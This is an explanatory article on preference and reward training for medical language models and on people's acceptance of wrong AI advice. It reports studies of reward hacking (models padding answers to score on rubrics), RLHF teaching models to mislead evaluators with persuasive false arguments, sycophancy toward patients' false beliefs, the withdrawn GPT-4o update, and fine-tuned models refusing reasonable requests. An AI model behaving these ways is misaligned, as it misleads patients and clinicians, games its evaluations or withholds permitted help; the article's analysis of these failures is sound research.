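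In GRPO, the reward can come from a reward model, a comparison with a patient's record, or another language model that works through a checklist. GRPO therefore uses people's preferences only if the developers build them into the reward.

### Who chooses the winner?

Physicians and the public often prefer different answers. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 7,034 pairs of health-related answers for *ClinAlign*, a project led by the Chinese company Ant Group. The pairs came from public datasets in which users had compared models' answers. Three physicians then judged each pair. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, so two physicians picked the same answer about 70% of the time on average. Physicians agreed with the user's choice only 60% to 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

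A model trained on the users' choices would therefore learn something different from one trained on the physicians' choices. Physicians are better able to spot a dangerous omission, but patients know whether an answer made sense to them.

Expert comparisons are expensive, so developers often create preference pairs automatically. They label an existing answer, such as a radiologist's report, as preferred and the model's own attempt as rejected. Nobody has compared the two, so developers are assuming that the existing answer is better in every respect the model can learn from, including length and phrasing.

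### A test in infertility care

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, compared SFT, DPO and GRPO using 8,201 patient records from one Chinese hospital. (This is a different Liu from the one who summarised clinicians' override comments.) The model received details such as age, hormone levels and ultrasound reports. It had to give the type of infertility, a diagnosis, a treatment technique, a drug regimen to stimulate the ovaries and a starting dose, and explain its reasoning. The decisions in the training answers came from the records, but a language model wrote the reasoning, guided by six sample cases that two expert physicians had curated.

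DPO and GRPO both started from the fine-tuned model and used 1,678 cases, many of which that model had got wrong. GRPO's reward was

reward = 0.2 × type + 0.3 × technique + 0.3 × regimen + 0.2 × dose

The first three parts earned 1 for matching the record and 0 otherwise. A dose earned 1 if within 25 units of the recorded dose and 0.5 if within 50. An answer with the recorded type and technique, a different regimen and a dose 40 units too high would earn 0.2 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6. The reward didn't cover the diagnosis or the reasoning, and it included no preferences.

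| Agreement with the record | SFT alone | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of infertility | 92.57% | 92.20% | 92.57% |
| Technique | 73.81% | 75.03% | 76.49% |
| Drug regimen | 63.70% | 60.90% | 62.36% |
| Average of these three | 76.69% | 76.04% | 77.14% |
| Diagnosis, at least partial match | 87.45% | 41.29% | 89.40% |

Accuracy in this study means agreement with the hospital's past decisions, which may not have been the best ones. Several drug regimens can suit the same patient, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable alternatives.

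GRPO's lead in average accuracy was also tiny. Across about 820 test patients, it amounts to roughly 22 more matching techniques and 11 fewer matching regimens, a net gain of 11 decisions out of about 2,460. Liu and colleagues did not test whether chance could explain this gain. They also ran the fine-tuned model on both the training and test patients when assembling the extra cases, and any test patients among those cases would have given GRPO an advantage.

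Specialists in reproductive medicine then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer as the best in 51.2% of cases, GRPO's in 26.2% and the physicians' original plan in 22.7%. Their ratings of the two models, on a scale from 1 to 5, were much closer:

| Physicians' assessment | SFT alone | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 4.04 | 3.99 |
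| Clinical reasoning | 4.17 | 4.08 |
| Feasibility of treatment | 4.21 | 4.09 |
| Hallucination rate | 18.6% | 15.0% |

The differences in reasoning and feasibility were statistically significant, but only barely so after correction for multiple tests. GRPO produced fewer hallucinations (irrelevant or invented information in the reasoning).

Liu and colleagues suggest that the model's reasoning became less clear under GRPO because the reward covered only the final decisions, whereas SFT had also trained the model to imitate the reasoning. They didn't test this by adding a reward for good reasoning. Another possible explanation is the reviewers' low opinion of the original plans. GRPO rewarded the model for agreeing with those plans, so the reviewers would not necessarily see a higher score as an improvement.

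The study doesn't show whether training on preferences raises acceptance. Physicians never rated the DPO model, and GRPO learned from records. The reviewers also judged written answers about past patients and did not have to act on them.

### Why did DPO damage the diagnoses?

In the first table, partial matches on diagnosis fell from 87% to 41% after DPO. Liu and colleagues always labelled the recorded answer as preferred and the fine-tuned model's answer as rejected, even when the model was right, which may help explain the fall. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the model had matched the record on both technique and regimen. If its diagnoses were about as good in these cases as in the test set, most of the rejected answers also contained at least one correct diagnosis. DPO then pushed the model away from largely correct answers, and the DPO loss could fall even if the preferred answers also became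 less likely.

Liu and colleagues offer another, related hypothesis. The preferred and rejected texts had much in common, which diluted the signal from the parts that differed, and the model may have fallen back on a few simple, common patterns. Rerunning DPO using only the pairs in which the model had made a mistake, and correcting only that mistake, would help test this.

### Learning style instead of clinical content

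Research on medical images supports the idea that automatically built preference pairs can teach a model the wrong thing. In *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied large vision-language models (LVLMs), which take both images and text, that answer questions about scans and write X-ray reports. The reference answers were often shorter and more structured than the models' own. When the references were used as the preferred answers, DPO taught the model to copy their length. The model got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, but its clinical accuracy stalled.

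The researchers also examined which words DPO affected. They gave the same chest X-ray reports to three models, one trained with DPO, one with a variant of DPO and one with their own method, FIRE-MPO. For each report, they recorded which model's training most increased the probability of the medical words. The DPO model came first in only 14% of reports, compared with 59% for FIRE-MPO. For the non-medical words, DPO came first most often, in 36% of reports.

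FIRE-MPO builds preference pairs by editing the model's own answer. If the model writes that a shadow is in the right lung when it is in the left, the preferred answer is the same sentence with "right" changed to "left". If the answer is already correct, a language model inserts a plausible error to create the rejected answer. The two answers have the same style, and the reward applies only to the words that differ.

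The method has two further parts. It blurs the relevant area of the image with noise and reverses the preference, so that the model learns not to assert a finding it can't see. It also penalises the model for drifting from its original behaviour. To separate the effect of the pairs from that of the new loss, the researchers tested combinations of the two on SLAKE, a set of questions about medical images:

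| Preference pairs | DPO loss | FIRE-MPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser both in the reference's style | 62.0 | 63.8 |
| Only the wrong words edited | 64.3 | 68.1 |

Editing only the wrong words improved the score with either loss, and combining the edited pairs with the new loss worked best. The drift penalty was essential for longer texts. Without it, the score for X-ray reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4. Across all the tests, FIRE-MPO beat ordinary DPO by about 5 points on each of two models. Automatic measures and a language model produced these scores, so the study doesn't show whether radiologists would accept more of the reports.

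Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation*, identified the same problem and proposed a similar solution. Their software lists the findings in the reference report and in the model's report, then sorts the differences into invented findings, missed findings and findings with the wrong status, such as "present" instead of "absent". A language model uses these differences to write the preferred report, which combines the facts of the reference report with the wording of the model's report.

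### Training for soothing answers

Developers sometimes use preferences to change a model's style. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, wanted a model to comfort worried patients without losing medical content. They started with real exchanges from a website where doctors often reply briefly. A language model rewrote the patients' questions to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and rewrote the doctors' replies to be reassuring. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the reassuring replies to the doctors' original ones.

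Another language model scored the answers for empathy, comfort and reassurance. The average score was 0.54 for the original model and 0.67 after DPO. Instructing the original model to respond to emotion raised its average to 0.64, so most of the improvement was possible without further training.

To check medical knowledge, Tsai and Chen measured how many words the answers shared with the doctors' original replies. The score rose from 12.8 out of 100 to 23.8 with DPO and 27.3 with SFT. DPO's lower score is consistent with its training, which treated the doctor's reply as the worse answer in every pair. But shared words are a poor test of medical accuracy, because "you need antibiotics" and "you don't need antibiotics" have almost all their words in common.

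No patients or clinicians chose the preferred responses or judged the results. The study shows that DPO can make a small model sound more reassuring, but not that patients feel better or follow the advice. The training also rewards reassurance even when a patient has good reason to worry, which could encourage sycophancy.

Tsai and Chen also tried Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. It did no better than SFT on emotion, but it could be useful where hospitals have thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than preference pairs.

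### Learning from clinicians' edits

Software that drafts clinical notes can collect preferences during ordinary work. A doctor corrects the draft before signing it, which produces a worse and a better version of the same note. The edits also show which words the doctor objected to, which a choice between two notes would not.

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, developed a method called SALT to use this detail. It lines up the draft with the edited version and treats each word according to what happened to it. Their example is a draft that says "patient takes one aspirin daily", which the user changes to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin":

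| Words | What the user did | Loss for each word | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| patient, aspirin | Kept them | −log p | More likely |
| doesn't, want, to, take | Added them | −log p | More likely |
| takes, one, daily | Removed them | −log(1 − p) | Less likely |

Here p is the model's probability for the word. If the model gives a removed word a probability of 0.8, the loss for that word is 1.61. Lowering the probability to 0.3 reduces the loss to 0.36.

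The data came from notes edited by 10 physicians or their scribes, and 70 of these notes were used for training. On a measure of word overlap with the edited notes, SALT scored 58.4, compared with 57.8 for ordinary fine-tuning on the edited text. Mixing in older training data and treating it the same way raised the score to 60.4 and kept the model from getting worse at the kind of notes it was originally trained on.

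Yao and colleagues found that SALT did better than DPO on these edits. Users had changed only about 6% of the tokens, so the preferred and rejected notes were nearly identical. *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024) explains that when two summaries differ only slightly, DPO tends to reward and penalise many of the same words. Yao and colleagues compared the methods on a small, old model, so the size of SALT's advantage may differ on current ones.

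A more serious problem is that a correct edit can still be a bad training example. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 consultations from software that drafts notes for clinicians, and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. For example, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the draft was written. The note is then correct, but a model trained to make such additions without seeing the result will learn to invent laboratory results.

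Real edits are private, so Jeong and colleagues simulated them for a public experiment. Three small models summarised hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each summary to match the content and style of one written by a clinician. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the edited summaries:

| Model | Overlap with clinicians' medical terms | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
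| Qwen | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

The summaries became more like the clinicians' own but less faithful to the patients' records. A developer who measured only how closely they resembled the clinicians' summaries would have missed the loss of faithfulness.

To prevent the loss of accuracy, GPT-5.5 split each set of changes into single edits, checked them against the earlier notes and reversed any clinical change that the notes didn't support. Training on the filtered summaries kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the loss. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of 10 hospital stays. For 8 of the stays, they judged the original model's summary better supported than the one from the model trained on unfiltered edits. With filtering, they judged the trained model's summary at least as well supported as the original model's for 9 stays.

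A second filter also removed edits that seemed to reflect one clinician's taste, such as a preference for bullet points. These edits were harder to identify reliably, and GPT-5.5 agreed with experts on whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases. For two of the three models, removing these edits reduced the gain in overlap with clinicians' summaries, so some of the removed edits were probably useful. A developer could keep personal edits to adapt the software to the clinician who made them.

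### Physician-written criteria as rewards

Physicians can also state in advance what a good answer should contain. In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations built with 262 physicians from 60 countries. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that each conversation has its own physician-written marking scheme. The schemes contain about 48,000 criteria in total, and a language model, GPT-4.1, marks the answers against them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, GPT-4.1's marks matched doctors' marks about as often as doctors' marks matched each other's.

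Each criterion carries positive or negative points. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the score is the total points for the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total positive points available. Suppose a question about a feverish baby has three positive criteria: advising urgent care (10 points), asking the baby's age (5) and using plain language (5). A fourth criterion subtracts 8 points for recommending aspirin. An answer that advises urgent care in plain language but recommends aspirin scores (10 + 5 − 8) / 20 = 0.35.

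HealthBench was designed for testing, but researchers now also train on it, using the score as a GRPO reward. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026), for example, uses 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. Training a model to imitate good answers may not be enough to improve its answers to new questions. When Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers written to meet the criteria for 3,000 HealthBench questions, its score on those questions rose from 41% to about 52%, but its score on 2,000 new questions showed no lasting improvement.

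Lyu and colleagues therefore wrote new criteria for their 7,034 pairs and used them as GRPO rewards. GPT-5.1 drafted criteria for each question after seeing which answer most of the physicians had preferred. Physicians then revised the drafts until two of them agreed. This took 111 physicians about 632 hours and cost $15,173, or just over $2 per question. To avoid that cost for further questions, the team condensed the recurring criteria into 119 general principles, from which GPT-5.1 could write new ones. The table shows the results for a model with 4 billion parameters:

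| Source of the criteria | HealthBench, hard questions | HealthBench, all questions | Separate safety and ethics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training on criteria | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| General principles, same questions | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| General principles, 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |

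The unrevised drafts, which were already guided by the physicians' choices between answers, account for most of the gain on hard questions. The physicians' revisions added 4.1 points on HealthBench as a whole, but the safety score was lower than with the drafts. The general principles did about as well as the revised criteria, which suggests that a company can reuse physicians' judgements on questions the physicians have never seen. Lyu and colleagues note that the training mainly improved helpfulness and safety, with less consistent gains in reasoning.

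### When good criteria add up to a bad answer

When a reward adds up points, a model can make up for a serious omission with several minor strengths. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this in a small model trained with GRPO on medical checklists, with a weighted sum as the reward. After training, the model's HealthBench score on the detailed criteria for each conversation rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of physicians' criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

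After training, the model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. When the reward is a weighted sum, a reminder to drink fluids can add as much to it as a correct judgement of urgency, and the reminder is much easier to produce. The model can therefore raise its reward by adding easy advice. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better.

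Cutting the answers by 42% did not make them more appropriate, so length was not the whole problem. The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups, such as ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels its points.

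Suppose a checklist has ten equally weighted criteria, three of them about urgency. An answer that misses only one of the urgency criteria scores 0.9 under a simple sum. If the three form one group, the answer loses the points for all three and scores 0.7. It still gets credit for the other groups, so ProRubric reduces the incentive to pad an answer but does not remove it.

With ProRubric, appropriateness reached 36.8, compared with 26.0 under the weighted sum, and the score on the detailed criteria rose to 35.0. But appropriateness was still well below the 54.1 the model scored before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also reports that evaluations of leading models now deduct points for long answers on HealthBench. This discourages padding, but a short answer can still leave out something the patient needs to know. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but a language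 model applied them, so nobody yet knows how often a doctor or a worried parent would prefer the retrained model's answers.

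## When do people accept wrong advice?

A worried parent may approve of a reassuring answer about a baby's fever whether or not the answer is right. If developers train a model on such approval, it may simply learn to reassure. This objection to training for acceptance has three steps:

1. Training on approval makes a model produce more of what people approve.
2. People can't always tell right answers from wrong ones.
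3. Training can therefore increase approval of wrong answers.

Researchers can test the first step by measuring approval before and after training, and the second by showing people answers whose accuracy is known. The third needs separate evidence, because training on approval could also make a model more accurate if people approve right answers more often than wrong ones. Researchers therefore have to check how training changes the wrong answers.

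In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with RLHF on two non-medical tasks, answering questions about a long text and writing programs. Evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer, which came with an argument in its favour, or ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
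|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, public votes on chatbots' answers | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, evaluators with no time limit | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The models learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators usually tried. The second row is the most troubling, because the training judgements came from people who could take as long as they liked. The models were small and the evaluators were hurried, so the effect could be smaller elsewhere. But a patient reading about a drug may have nothing to check the answer against, whereas these evaluators could consult the text.

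*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. In the simplest case, every answer that agrees scores g points more than every answer that corrects the user. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(s × g), where s is the strength of the training. If a model starts out agreeing with false beliefs 20% of the time (odds of 0.25), training with s and g both at 1 raises the odds to 0.68 and the rate to 40%. With s at 2 and g still at 1, the rate rises to 65%. This training is much safer for a model that already rarely agrees with false beliefs, since a rate of 1% rises only to 2.7% when s and g are both 1.

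Using the scores to pick answers has a similar effect without any training. If the model that agrees 20% of the time writes four answers and the user sees the highest-scoring one, that answer will agree with the user 59% of the time. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common in their experiments. This bias can come from the raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier analysis of preference data in which people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

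### Lay readers and inaccurate answers

There is direct medical evidence for the second step. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health service, and had the language model GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians rated the accuracy of 56% of the AI answers as high and 44% as low. The journal *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

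In three experiments with about 100 people each, every participant read ten questions with answers drawn from 30 by doctors, 30 accurate ones by the AI and 30 inaccurate ones by the AI. In the first, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In the second, they rated the answers without knowing the source:

| Average rating | Doctors | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
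|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers called 87% of the inaccurate AI answers valid and were about as willing to follow them as the doctors' replies. They rated the accurate AI answers a little higher on every measure, so their approval may contain some information about accuracy, but not much.

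The "low accuracy" label covers doubtful answers as well as wrong ones, since an answer received it if three physicians said "maybe" and one said "yes". Participants also only imagined being the patient, and a real patient might check the advice more carefully or be too frightened to check it.

### Clinicians and wrong advice

Medical experience offers some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions to 19.8% with wrong ones among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

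Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to stop them accepting wrong advice from it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critically evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three cases. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment.

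The average understates the effect of a single piece of bad advice because both groups received sound recommendations for the other three cases. If they did equally well on those, the gap on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician also notes that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explaining an AI's recommendation doesn't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more when advice is harder to check. Wen and colleagues found something similar. In their study, every answer about the text came with an argument, and training made the arguments for wrong answers more persuasive.

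*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in ordinary care, is more encouraging. It compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, which is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence that physicians rejected the chatbot's errors, because they could adopt an occasional wrong suggestion without changing the notes much overall.

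### Sycophancy in medical models

In these experiments, the wrong advice was the same whatever the person believed. A sycophantic model instead adjusts its advice to match what the user already thinks, which makes its errors harder to notice.

*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. Each model read a case and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another model, playing the patient, then insisted three times on a wrong diagnosis without mentioning any new symptom. The tested models ranked this diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. The most persuasive patient claimed to have a rare disease that doctors had long dismissed, and succeeded 43.0% of the time.

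| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis when the patient suggested a plausible alternative | Adopted a disease that does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | 2.8% |
| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 50.0% |

Some of these changes did no harm because the first diagnosis was already wrong, so accuracy is a better measure of the damage. On exam-style cases with a plausible wrong belief, Gemma's accuracy fell by 31.9 points. MedGemma, the same base model with extra medical training, lost 17.1. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models of the two most popular chat assistants at the time of the test, lost about 12 points each. They almost never accepted an invented disease, but they still gave up many correct diagnoses. Manoranjan and colleagues ran all the models with extended reasoning off, so the results may not hold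 for models that reason before they answer.

Patients who disagreed without naming a disease changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. A test that counted only agreement with the patient's belief would miss these changes.

Sycophancy also affects advice about what to do. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) put 20 models through 600 conversations in which a user pressed for approval of something unsafe, such as taking two products that both contain acetaminophen. Models agreed in 5.9% of their first replies. After the user appealed to personal experience, the rate was 58.5%, and by the fifth turn it was 75.7%. GPT-5.4-Mini agreed at least once in 50.3% of its conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 94.7%. A language model graded the answers and counted any support for the user's plan as unsafe, even with warnings. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered the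 overall rate of unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%.

Some models become vague under pressure. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms. When the patient was anxious about treatment, Claude kept its choice of treatment but hedged in 19.4% of cases.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

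OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

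User approval misled OpenAI twice, first in training and then in testing. Before the launch, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update because of the users' positive response. It has since called this the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over such problems even when user tests look good.

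This is the clearest case of the objection proving right in a widely used product, but the evidence is one company's early account of its own mistake. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage came from the ratings.

### When a clinician's own error comes back

Doctors can also steer a model without putting any pressure on it. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this with 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They used eight models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each configuration suggested diagnoses and next steps 20 times per case under three conditions:

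- It saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's list, which included the correct diagnosis and suitable next steps.
- It also saw a misleading list, which left out the correct diagnosis and proposed steps that an inexperienced doctor might take.

The model was instructed to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses still rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

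With the expert's list, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average, and all 21 configurations improved. Part of this gain must come from copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. With the misleading list, models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant in 14 configurations and largest for GPT-4o, at 29.8 points.

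The harmful next steps are more worrying. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading steps by the worst harm they could cause. The table shows how many of them the models repeated, averaged over all the configurations:

| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one of 20 runs | Repeated in more than half of the runs |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
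| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

The first column overstates the clinician's influence, because models sometimes propose bad steps on their own. One version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but the misleading list barely increased its overlap with those steps.

The second column shows the effect of a simple safeguard, which is to run the model 20 times and keep only the steps that appear in most runs. This filter also removed about a fifth of an expert's helpful suggestions. Lopez and colleagues also tried adding a statement that the clinician was not confident, telling the model that the clinician was inexperienced, or both. In three models, these prompts cut the share of moderately harmful steps that appeared in most runs from 24.2% to 1.2%, and largely restored the lost diagnoses without reducing the benefit of expert input. They worked less well for the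 most dangerous steps. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of the potentially fatal ones at least once without the prompts and between 37.0% and 51.9% with them.

Lopez and colleagues did not study how doctors respond to these answers. But a doctor will probably accept an answer that repeats the doctor's own hunch and seems to be an independent opinion, and a hospital that measures acceptance would count this as a success.

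### When should a model give way?

Defenders of training for acceptance can reply that correct advice is useless if people reject it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024), a randomised trial of 50 physicians, found that access to a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who used conventional resources, so those with access to it did not make full use of it.

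Clinicians' overrides show that people can also disagree with a model because they have information it lacks. Manoranjan and colleagues deliberately excluded this possibility by never letting the patient add a symptom. Outside such a test, a patient may reject a diagnosis of appendicitis because they have already had their appendix removed, and a model that ignored this objection would be worse than a sycophantic one.

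Lopez and colleagues measured both sides of this problem by having a simulated clinician argue for a different diagnosis after a model had chosen one. The second and third columns below show the share of cases in which the model switched. The other columns give estimates, based on those rates, of how many of 100 disagreements would end with the model holding the correct diagnosis, assuming that either the clinician or the model is initially right.

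| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Clinician right in 20 of 100 | Clinician right in 50 | Clinician right in 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% | 22 | 52 | 81 |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% | 61 | 70 | 80 |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26% | 6% | 80 | 60 | 40 |

The stubborn model does best when the clinician is usually wrong and worst when the clinician is usually right. Training only for agreement will move a model towards the first row, and training only against sycophancy may move it towards the last. Developers would do better to train a model to respond to the quality of the argument. Most models already do this to some extent, since 20 of the 21 configurations were more likely to follow a plausible wrong argument than a poor one.

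### Safeguards against rewarding errors

Developers can ask physicians instead of users to rate the answers, but physicians have biases of their own. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them much less accurate than the doctors' answers, while a separate group who did not know found no significant difference. So raters should not know who wrote an answer. They also need a reliable reference, such as the patient's later test results, because Wen and colleagues' second reward shows that unlimited time is not enough.

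A second safeguard is to score correctness and manner separately. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for manner, and another scores 0.5 and 0.95. The second wins if the developer adds the scores, but only the first qualifies if an answer must first reach 0.8 for correctness. Patients could then compare the clarity and kindness of answers that physicians have judged safe.

Even when manner and accuracy are scored separately, however, training one can affect the other. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained for a warmer style made more errors, and that the increase was larger when users stated their own beliefs. Preference training can also teach style at the expense of clinical content, as DPO did with X-ray reports. Developers should therefore retest a model's accuracy after training its manner, and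 include users who are mistaken or upset in the test.

Patients' outcomes provide an independent check but arrive slowly. A quicker check is to give users cases with known answers, include deliberately wrong advice in some of them, and record how often users accept the wrong advice before and after the model is trained. If that share rises, the model has become more persuasive even when it is wrong. OpenAI's user test could not have revealed this, because it measured only whether people liked and used the model.

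Finally, developers can train a model to reject bad requests. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to explain, for example, why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. Three GPT models complied all 50 times, although earlier tests had shown that they could match the names. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 such requests with suitable refusals. The fine-tuned model rejected all 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in its training data, up from 12 before. Its scores on general medical and knowledge tests hardly changed.

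But the fine-tuned model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a smaller model, Llama3-8B, with only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this an acceptable balance and note that the models explained their refusals, but a patient whose sensible question was refused might disagree. Shapira and colleagues propose a more limited correction, which subtracts just enough reward from agreement to stop training from increasing it. In the earlier example, taking one point from answers that endorse a false belief would keep the rate of such answers at 20%. This correction is difficult to apply because developers must know which beliefs are false. A penalty on all agreement would also discourage the model from accepting a patient's valid correction. Developers could include equal numbers of right and wrong objections in the training data, so that a model that rejected them all would fail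 half of the cases.

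## How should accuracy and acceptance be weighed when choosing a model?

People ignore some accurate models and follow some inaccurate ones, so a hospital choosing a model needs to know how accuracy and acceptance combine in the final decisions. If users accept or reject each piece of advice as a whole, the calculation is short:

T = h + p(m − h)

Team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is T = h + p(m − h). Here p is the share of cases in which the user accepts the model's advice, and m and h are the model's and the user's accuracy in those cases. The formula adds the gain from accepted advice to the user's own accuracy, assuming that the user is equally accurate in the remaining cases.

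Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of patients correctly without help. They accept Model A's advice in only 40% of cases, and it is right in 90% of those, so team accuracy is 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.84. They accept Model B's advice in 70% of cases, and it is right in 85% of those, so team accuracy is 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.835. B is slightly worse despite its much higher acceptance. Doctors would have to accept its advice in 80% of cases for it to match A.

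The two results are too close to separate in practice, because a trial would need roughly 85,000 cases per model to have a good chance of detecting a difference of half a percentage point. The hospital could reasonably decide on other grounds, such as how much it expects to raise acceptance through better timing or staff training. Every extra 10 points of acceptance add 1 point to team accuracy with A but only half a point with B.

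### Which advice do users accept?

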